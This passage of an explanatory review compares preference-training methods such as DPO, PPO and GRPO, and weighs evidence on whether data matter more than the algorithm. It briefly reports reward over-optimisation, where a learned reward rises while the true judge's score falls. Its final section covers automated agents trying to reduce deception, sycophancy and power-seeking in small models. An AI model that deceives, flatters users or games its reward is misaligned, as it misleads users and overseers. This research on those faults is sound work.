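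When Sun and colleagues replaced the true judge with a reward model trained on the preference pairs, the online models barely improved on SFT and did much worse than DPO trained on the fixed pairs. During training, the learned model's rewards kept rising while the true judge's rewards fell. A developer with only a fixed set of human labels is in this position, and may do better with DPO.

Offline methods can gain some of the online advantage by using new data in each round of training. Sun and colleagues trained the 70B model for several rounds, generating and scoring a new fixed dataset before each offline round. The online and offline versions both improved with every round, and the gap between them shrank. After three rounds, the online model won 93.8% of comparisons on AlpacaEval's prompts, up from 85.5% after one.

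Li found a similar advantage for online training on GSM8K. A 1.5B model scored 58.0% with a version of GRPO and 49.1% with DPO, but the GRPO version took about eight times as many GPU-hours. GRPO's reward came from checking the model's new answers, so the two methods learned from different information.

The exact formula mattered a great deal in online training. Two other versions of GRPO, which treat an answer as a whole instead of token by token, scored 39.6% and 5.2%. The second failed, with most of its updates cut off by a limit meant to keep training stable. Li's small estimate for the effect of the loss therefore applies only to training on fixed pairs.

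In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger search, testing 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 runs, all with two-billion-parameter Gemma models. For most algorithms they tried 27 combinations of settings, with three values each for the learning rate, the KL penalty and one setting specific to the algorithm. A seven-billion-parameter Gemma judge then compared each algorithm's best model with the SFT model on 200 prompts. The table shows some of the win rates (%).

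| Algorithm | Reddit summaries | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75 | 68 |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69 | 69 |
| DPO (online) | 69 | 69 |
| IPO | 69 | 51 |
| PPO | 58 | 59 |
| KTO | 57 | 59 |
| Deep Q-network | 35 | 42 |

REINFORCE, a simple method from 1992, subtracts an average reward, called the baseline, from an answer's reward and raises the answer's probability in proportion to the result. A deep Q-network, a method best known for playing video games, estimates the future reward of each possible next token.

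Scores on summaries vary by 40 points across algorithms, but much of that range comes from methods that developers rarely use on language models. Among the better-known methods, DPO beat PPO by 11 points on summaries and 10 on HH-RLHF, whereas Ivison and colleagues had found PPO slightly ahead. These results don't directly conflict, because Spangher and colleagues collected new preferences during DPO training, which gave DPO one of PPO's main advantages without needing a value model.

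An algorithm's ranking can depend heavily on the task. IPO matched DPO on summaries but fell 18 points behind on HH-RLHF, a gap too large to explain by the choice of 200 prompts. IPO's best learning rate on HH-RLHF was ten times DPO's, so the gap may come from the training settings as well as the loss.

The judge is a more general weakness. Spangher and colleagues estimate that it picks the better answer 70% of the time. If its mistakes were random, a model that was always better than the SFT model would win only about 70% of comparisons, and a true difference of ten points between two algorithms would show up as four. The real differences among the best methods could therefore be larger than they appear in the table. GRPO's score of 75% is above that limit, which could be luck or a sign that the judge shares some of the training reward model's preferences.

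Many of the best settings used the lowest learning rate in the search, 1e-7, so some algorithms might have improved further at a lower rate.

### The values a model expresses

Models trained with different algorithms can get similar test scores and still behave differently. Bhatia and colleagues looked for such differences in the opinions models express. At many points during training, they asked Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o then classified each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral.

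SFT changed the models' positions early and strongly. On immigration, SFT on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points. Training the same base model on Alpaca instead raised its share of supportive answers by 15 points. Both changes matched the training data, where 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive.

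Preference training on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF then changed the models' positions less. Bhatia and colleagues call its effect minimal, but some of their UltraFeedback figures are larger. Support for climate action rose by 1 point with DPO, 20 with PPO and 27 with SimPO. In most pairs in these datasets, the chosen and rejected answers take nearly the same position, so the labels provide little signal to shift a model in any particular direction.

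To provide a stronger signal, the team had a large Qwen model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. The chosen answer was the supportive one in some runs and the opposing one in others. The table shows how the share of answers taking the chosen position changed, in percentage points, for the Llama model trained on WildChat.

| Topic | Chosen position | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
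|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | Support | 0 | +53 | +15 |
| Immigration | Oppose | +8 | +46 | +2 |
| Abortion | Support | −1 | +84 | +43 |
| Abortion | Oppose | +1 | +90 | 0 |
| Climate action | Support | +5 | +44 | +24 |
| Climate action | Oppose | +4 | +57 | +2 |

The three algorithms produced very different models from the same data. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the loss functions. They say PPO's KL penalty keeps the model near its starting point, and SimPO stops pushing once a pair reaches the target margin.

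The learning rates could also explain the difference. DPO ran at 1e-5, 20 times the 5e-7 used for PPO and SimPO, so each training step could change the model more. Bhatia and colleagues cite Tunstall and colleagues as one source for their DPO settings, but the Zephyr model from that work also used 5e-7 for DPO. Bhatia and colleagues varied SimPO's margin and found little change. If the margin had been limiting how far the model moved, raising it should have let the model move further. A run with equal learning rates, or a separate search for each method, would help show how much of the difference comes from the losses.

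The KL penalty doesn't fully explain PPO's result either. When PPO started from a model trained on Alpaca, with opposing answers as the chosen ones, opposition rose by 37 points on immigration, 35 on abortion and 42 on climate action. (The paper prints the same figures for a Llama and a Qwen model, so one set is probably a copying error.) PPO can reward only the answers a model writes, and a model that learned to stay neutral from WildChat may seldom write an opposing one. If so, the SFT data determined how much PPO could change the model.

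## Whether data can be shown to matter more than the algorithm

A well-known version of the claim comes from Nathan Lambert, who worked with Ivison and colleagues on their study of DPO and PPO. In *RLHF roundup*, a 2024 post in the Interconnects newsletter, Lambert wrote that variants of an algorithm normally differ less than popular alignment datasets do, and called this one of the study's findings "in between the lines". At the time, one widely used training library offered seven loss functions for DPO alone.

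Ivison and colleagues compared DPO with PPO but tested no variants of DPO, citing earlier work for the view that the variants perform similarly. The narrow claim that the choice of dataset matters more than the choice of DPO-type loss therefore rests partly on other experiments. The wider claim that data matter more than any choice of algorithm also has to hold for online methods such as PPO.

Most studies can't show whether data or the algorithm matters more because they vary only one of them. Djuhera et al. and Pan et al. varied the data but mostly used DPO. Li used one set of mathematics problems, so Li's ranking of what matters most, from model size down to the loss, leaves out data. Spangher et al. used two datasets but evaluated each with a different test, so the scores can't show which dataset was better.

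### The study that varied both

Ivison and colleagues started from Tülu 2 13B, an SFT model built on Llama 2, and trained it with DPO separately on each of 14 preference datasets. Two of the 14 are versions of UltraFeedback, one using GPT-4's overall score for each answer and the other using the average of GPT-4's separate scores. The researchers evaluated each model on 11 tests in six categories. The original SFT model averaged 56.8.

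| Source of the preferences | Datasets | Pairs per dataset | Lowest average | Highest average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes on web forums | 2 | 500,000 | 56.9 (SHP-2) | 57.8 (StackExchange) |
| Human annotators and volunteers | 6 | 6,949 to 158,530 | 51.5 (Chatbot Arena 2024) | 58.1 (HH-RLHF) |
| Language models | 6 | 7,563 to 180,099 | 56.9 (AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 labels) | 61.0 (UltraFeedback, separate scores) |

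The averages span 9.5 points. Dataset size explains little of this, although the largest datasets had about 70 times as many pairs as the smallest. HelpSteer, with 9,270 pairs, scored 58.0, almost the same as HH-RLHF with 158,530.

To compare algorithms, the team ran PPO on five of the datasets. They cut the larger ones to 60,908 pairs, the size of UltraFeedback, and reran DPO on the smaller versions. PPO's reward model learned from the same pairs as DPO, and PPO used the same prompts.

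| Dataset | Pairs | DPO | PPO | Gain from PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 20,465 | 54.7 | 55.9 | +1.2 |
| StackExchange | 60,908 | 56.7 | 57.3 | +0.6 |
| HH-RLHF | 60,908 | 57.8 | 57.9 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | 60,908 | 58.4 | 58.7 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 60,908 | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.2 |

PPO scored higher than DPO on all five datasets, by 0.7 points on average. If the two algorithms were equally good, PPO would win all five about once in 32 tries. But the choice of dataset made a much larger difference. Even among the four datasets of equal size, DPO's averages differ by up to 4.3 points. About 96% of the variation among the ten averages in the table comes from differences between datasets, 3% from differences between algorithms, and 1% from the interaction between the two.

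This is the best direct evidence for the claim, and it is fairly strong for this model and these options. But the main tables give only one score per combination, and all the models come from the Tülu 2 family. Lambert reported in Interconnects that early attempts to use PPO on other base models had gone less well, so PPO's small lead may not carry over. But he had also heard in private conversations that PPO could beat DPO by well over 5% in industry.

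The study's abstract makes the contrast look larger than it is. Its figure of up to 8% for better data appears to be the gain over the SFT model, which includes the benefit of doing any preference training at all. Interconnects gives a fairer breakdown, in which DPO on HH-RLHF added 1.3 points to the SFT model's average, changing the data to UltraFeedback added another 2.9, and changing the algorithm to PPO added 1.2.

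Averages also hide large differences between algorithms. On Nectar, PPO scored 5.4 points higher than DPO in reasoning and 6.6 higher in coding, but 8.0 lower in truthfulness. These differences nearly cancel in the average, where PPO leads by only 0.3. The choice of algorithm would therefore matter much more to a developer who mainly wants a coding model than the average suggests.

Some changes to the data made no more difference than the algorithm did. Replacing UltraFeedback's overall scores with the average of its separate scores raised DPO's result from 60.3 to 61.0, a gain equal to PPO's average lead of 0.7. Ivison and colleagues also built three small versions of UltraFeedback from the answers of strong, middling and weak models, with 10,000 prompts each. DPO scored 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5, respectively. They concluded that correct labels matter more than good answers, which seems to conflict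 with Pan and colleagues' later finding that the quality of the chosen answers matters most.

### The Tülu 3 experiments

*Tulu 3* (2024) tested both data and losses during model development, but did not systematically vary the two together. It compares four algorithms on UltraFeedback, starting from an early SFT model that averaged 55.7. Length-normalised DPO is ordinary DPO with log-probabilities averaged over tokens.

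| Algorithm | Settings tried | Lowest average | Highest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 2 | 51.8 | 52.9 |
| DPO | 1 | 55.2 | 55.2 |
| PPO | 2 | 54.5 | 55.5 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 6 | 46.8 | 57.3 |

The best results of the four algorithms differ by 4.4 points, more than the gap between HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback in the earlier study. But the search tried six settings for the winner and only one for ordinary DPO. The settings mattered more than the choice of algorithm. With beta at 5 and the same learning rate, length-normalised DPO scored 53.4 after three passes over the data and 57.3 after one. With three passes, lowering beta from 5 to 2 reduced the score from 53.4 to 46.8.

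This also raises a doubt about the earlier comparison of DPO with PPO. Ivison and colleagues ran DPO for three passes on every dataset, following the Zephyr recipe. If ordinary DPO also does better with one pass, PPO's lead of 0.7 points could shrink or disappear.

The Tülu 3 team built its data by mixing prompts from several sources and generating new answers for most of them. Thirteen mixes had average scores between 60.8 and 62.3, and a fourteenth entry with no sources marked scored 60.5. Changing the model that judged the answers moved the average by at most 0.7 points, from 56.6 with Llama 3.1 70B to 57.3 with GPT-4o. The final mixes beat UltraFeedback by 1.8 points on the 8-billion-parameter model and by 3.3 on the 70-billion-parameter one. The team suspects that the larger model gained more because models weaker than it had written most of UltraFeedback's answers.

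Even within one dataset, the gain from more data depends on what the developer adds. Expanding UltraFeedback from 64,000 pairs to 383,000 by pairing up more of the existing answers barely changed the average score, but adding pairs with new prompts improved several scores.

In a later comparison, PPO and DPO had similar average scores, with PPO slightly behind. PPO took about 28 hours on two machines and DPO about 4 hours on one, a 14-fold difference in machine time. The team had not tuned the reward model and thought more tuning might raise PPO's score.

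### From the results to the claim

To conclude from results like these that data matter more, one needs three premises:

1. The datasets and algorithms in the experiments are a fair sample of the options.
2. The effect of the data is much the same whichever algorithm a developer uses.
3. It is possible to change the data and the algorithm separately.

Each premise has a problem, but some of the problems are less serious than they look.

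### Which options the studies sampled

The range of scores depends on which datasets researchers compare. In the study by Ivison and colleagues, the two lowest DPO averages came from the Chatbot Arena datasets, which lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 in one case and 58.1 in the other. The team suggests that the site's volunteers generally prefer more toxic answers. Without these two datasets, the range of DPO averages falls from 9.5 points to 4.8.

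In the Tülu 3 results, by contrast, scores differed by less than two points across data mixes and by more than ten across losses and training settings. The gap arose because the team tested reasonable mixes but some very poor settings, so it does not show that the algorithm matters far more than the data.

Fourteen datasets will also usually show a wider range than two algorithms, even if datasets and algorithms vary equally. For random draws from a normal distribution, the expected range is 1.13 standard deviations with two draws and 3.41 with fourteen. Dividing the observed ranges by these values gives a standard deviation of 2.8 points for datasets (9.5 / 3.41) and 0.6 for algorithms (0.7 / 1.13). This correction lowers the ratio of dataset to algorithm variation from about 14 to between 4 and 5. Two algorithms are too few for a good estimate, but the correction shows how much of the contrast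 can come from comparing more datasets than algorithms.

Publication probably also makes the samples of losses and datasets unequal. Researchers usually publish a new loss after it has beaten DPO on some test, which filters out most of the bad ones. Public datasets have not been filtered this way, and some are not obvious choices for training a general assistant. Chatbot Arena exists to rank models, and PRM800K contains only solutions to math problems.

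Tuning makes the comparison between data and algorithms more unequal. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (2025) reports that DPO, its length-normalised version and SimPO perform similarly at their best settings, but that their scores change very differently away from those settings. The finding that losses hardly differ therefore applies only to tuned losses. A fair comparison would set them against datasets cleaned and selected with similar care.

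The best reply to all this is that the observed range, whatever the reason for it, is the relevant one for a developer who was picking a public preference dataset in 2024. That developer had roughly this list to choose from and could lose several points by choosing badly. Choosing between two well-tested losses carried less risk.

The reply is weaker for a developer who already uses good data. Someone training an 8-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback could have gained 1.8 points from the Tülu 3 mix, while cutting the number of passes from three to one added 3.9 points in the team's experiment with length-normalised DPO. "Check the data first" is therefore good advice mainly for a developer who hasn't yet done so.

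### When the best data depend on the training

The second premise clearly fails in one small experiment. The Tülu 3 team trained a 70-billion-parameter model with DPO on two data mixes at several learning rates. The table shows the two rates they tried on both mixes.

| Learning rate | Earlier mix | Final mix |
|---|---|---|
| 5e-7 | 72.7 | 71.1 |
| 2e-7 | 71.2 | 74.4 |

The earlier mix is 1.6 points better at the higher rate, but the final mix is 3.2 points better at the lower rate. A team that tested only the higher rate would therefore have rejected its best data mix. Changing the mix adds 0.8 points when averaged over the two rates, and changing the rate adds the same amount when averaged over the two mixes. Neither average shows that the mix and the rate need to be chosen together. Each score seems to come from a single run, however, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain.

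The learning rate isn't part of the loss, but changing the algorithm can have the same kind of effect. In the study by Ivison and colleagues, coding scores across the five datasets ranged from 39.0 to 45.9 with DPO, a difference of 6.9 points, and from 45.6 to 47.7 with PPO, a difference of 2.1. The choice of data therefore mattered more with DPO. One possible reason is that PPO trains on the model's own answers, so a dataset with poor code can do less damage.

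Interactions matter less for the claim if the better dataset stays better under every algorithm, as it did in this study. DPO and PPO ranked the five datasets in the same order on the overall average, so a developer could have chosen UltraFeedback using DPO and kept it when moving to PPO.

Researchers who propose data selection methods have begun to check this with other losses. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) describes experiments with DPO and SimPO on two preference datasets, UltraFeedback and one with human labels. The method divides examples by the quality of their answers and how much that quality varies. In one comparison, training on the one-third of the data with consistently good answers gave better results than training on the full set.

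*Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) takes a similar approach. The researchers scored pairs with several measures of quality, kept the top 40% under each, and trained mainly with SimPO, using DPO as a check. Designs like these can show whether a way of choosing data works with more than one loss, but they are weaker evidence on whether data matters more than the algorithm, because two similar losses are a very small sample of algorithms.

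A proper test would pair each of several good datasets with each of several good algorithms, tune every combination separately, and repeat the runs. Five datasets and five algorithms, with 12 settings per combination and three seeds for the best setting of each, would take 300 tuning runs and 75 final runs. Spangher and colleagues did far more runs than this, although they used small models.

### When the algorithm makes the data

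With DPO on a fixed dataset, researchers can vary the data and the algorithm separately. In online methods such as PPO, the model writes the answers it learns from, so switching from DPO to PPO also changes most of the training text.

The final stage of *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses only the prompts from HH-RLHF, without the human preference labels or either of the original answers. The developers also tried HelpSteer3, whose prompts cover more varied tasks, but rewards rose slowly, and scientific reasoning and instruction-following got worse. The reward model had trouble scoring the answers reliably, which is apparently why the more varied prompts did harm.

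Some data are useful only with certain algorithms. Ivison and colleagues gave PPO the prompts from GSM8K's training set, without any preference labels. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model, accuracy on GSM8K's test problems rose from 46% to 62%. DPO can't use prompts without answers. With a weaker reward model trained on UltraFeedback, the mathematics prompts worked less well than UltraFeedback's own prompts. The 16-point gain needed the prompts, the reward model and PPO, so crediting any one of them alone would be arbitrary.

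The same problem affects the gains from online training in general. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, online training's lead shrank when the offline method also received new answers in each round. These results support the view that data matter more if the new answers count as data, but the opposite view if the decision to generate them counts as part of the algorithm. More experiments would not settle this, because the question is what "data" and "algorithm" mean.

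This objection does not apply to Lambert's original remark, which was about variants of one algorithm and popular datasets. In that setting, a developer can change either the DPO-type loss or the dataset while keeping the other fixed. The objection does count against the wider claim, which treats everything a developer might do as either data or algorithm.

### What automated researchers changed

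In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten faults, such as deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), in small open models. The agents could change the data, the training objective or both. They proposed 1,601 methods, and each had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

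The successful methods give mixed evidence on whether data matters more than the algorithm. One method for deception used the ordinary SFT loss, and most of its novelty was in its training data of about 2,000 to 2,600 examples. These included pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one, so the model had to respond to the truth of the statement. For power-seeking, 95% of the proposed methods used preference training, mostly DPO. In the runs on jailbreaks and on concealing uncertainty, the agents switched from SFT to preference training once preference training worked better.

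Chen and colleagues tested the question directly for sycophancy by restricting what the agents could change. The score is the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result closed by the best method, combined over several tests.

| What the agents could change | Gap closed (%) |
|---|---|
| SFT loss only, with unmodified public data | 6.0 |
| SFT loss only, with any permitted data | 4.5 |
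| SFT loss plus a KL term, with any permitted data | 18.7 |
| Any permitted method and data | 26.4 |

The KL term trains the model to match the output probabilities of a frozen copy of itself. Adding it closed about two thirds of the gap between the second row and the last. Freedom to construct data brought no gain under the SFT loss. Chen and colleagues conclude that the objective made the difference. They describe the result as a case study because it covers one fault, one two-billion-parameter model and one search per row.

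This is evidence against a general rule that data matter more, but the set-up favoured the objective in two ways. First, the rules banned training data from stronger models, the source of UltraFeedback and most other successful preference datasets. The agents could only rearrange public text, fill in templates or use the small model's own answers. Second, the score was a geometric mean, which stays low if a method fails on one test. On a test of feedback, SFT with public data closed 41.0% of the gap, compared with 67.7% for the unrestricted method. On a test built from personal disputes, it closed only 1.5%, compared with 33.3%, which pulled its combined score down to 6.0%.

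Data and objective are also hard to separate here. In the best unrestricted method, the agents altered the frozen copy's internal activity to make it less sycophantic, then trained the model to match the copy's outputs. Those outputs work like training examples, so improving the copy also improves the data, in one sense.

Another experiment in the same work allowed changes only to the data. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best dataset had about 2,400 examples, drawn from simple templates and public sources. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten faults, compared with 72% for the released version of Claude Opus 4.8. Changing only the data brought the model close to the released version on these faults. But the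 agents could not try new objectives, so the experiment can't show whether a different objective would have closed the seven-point gap.
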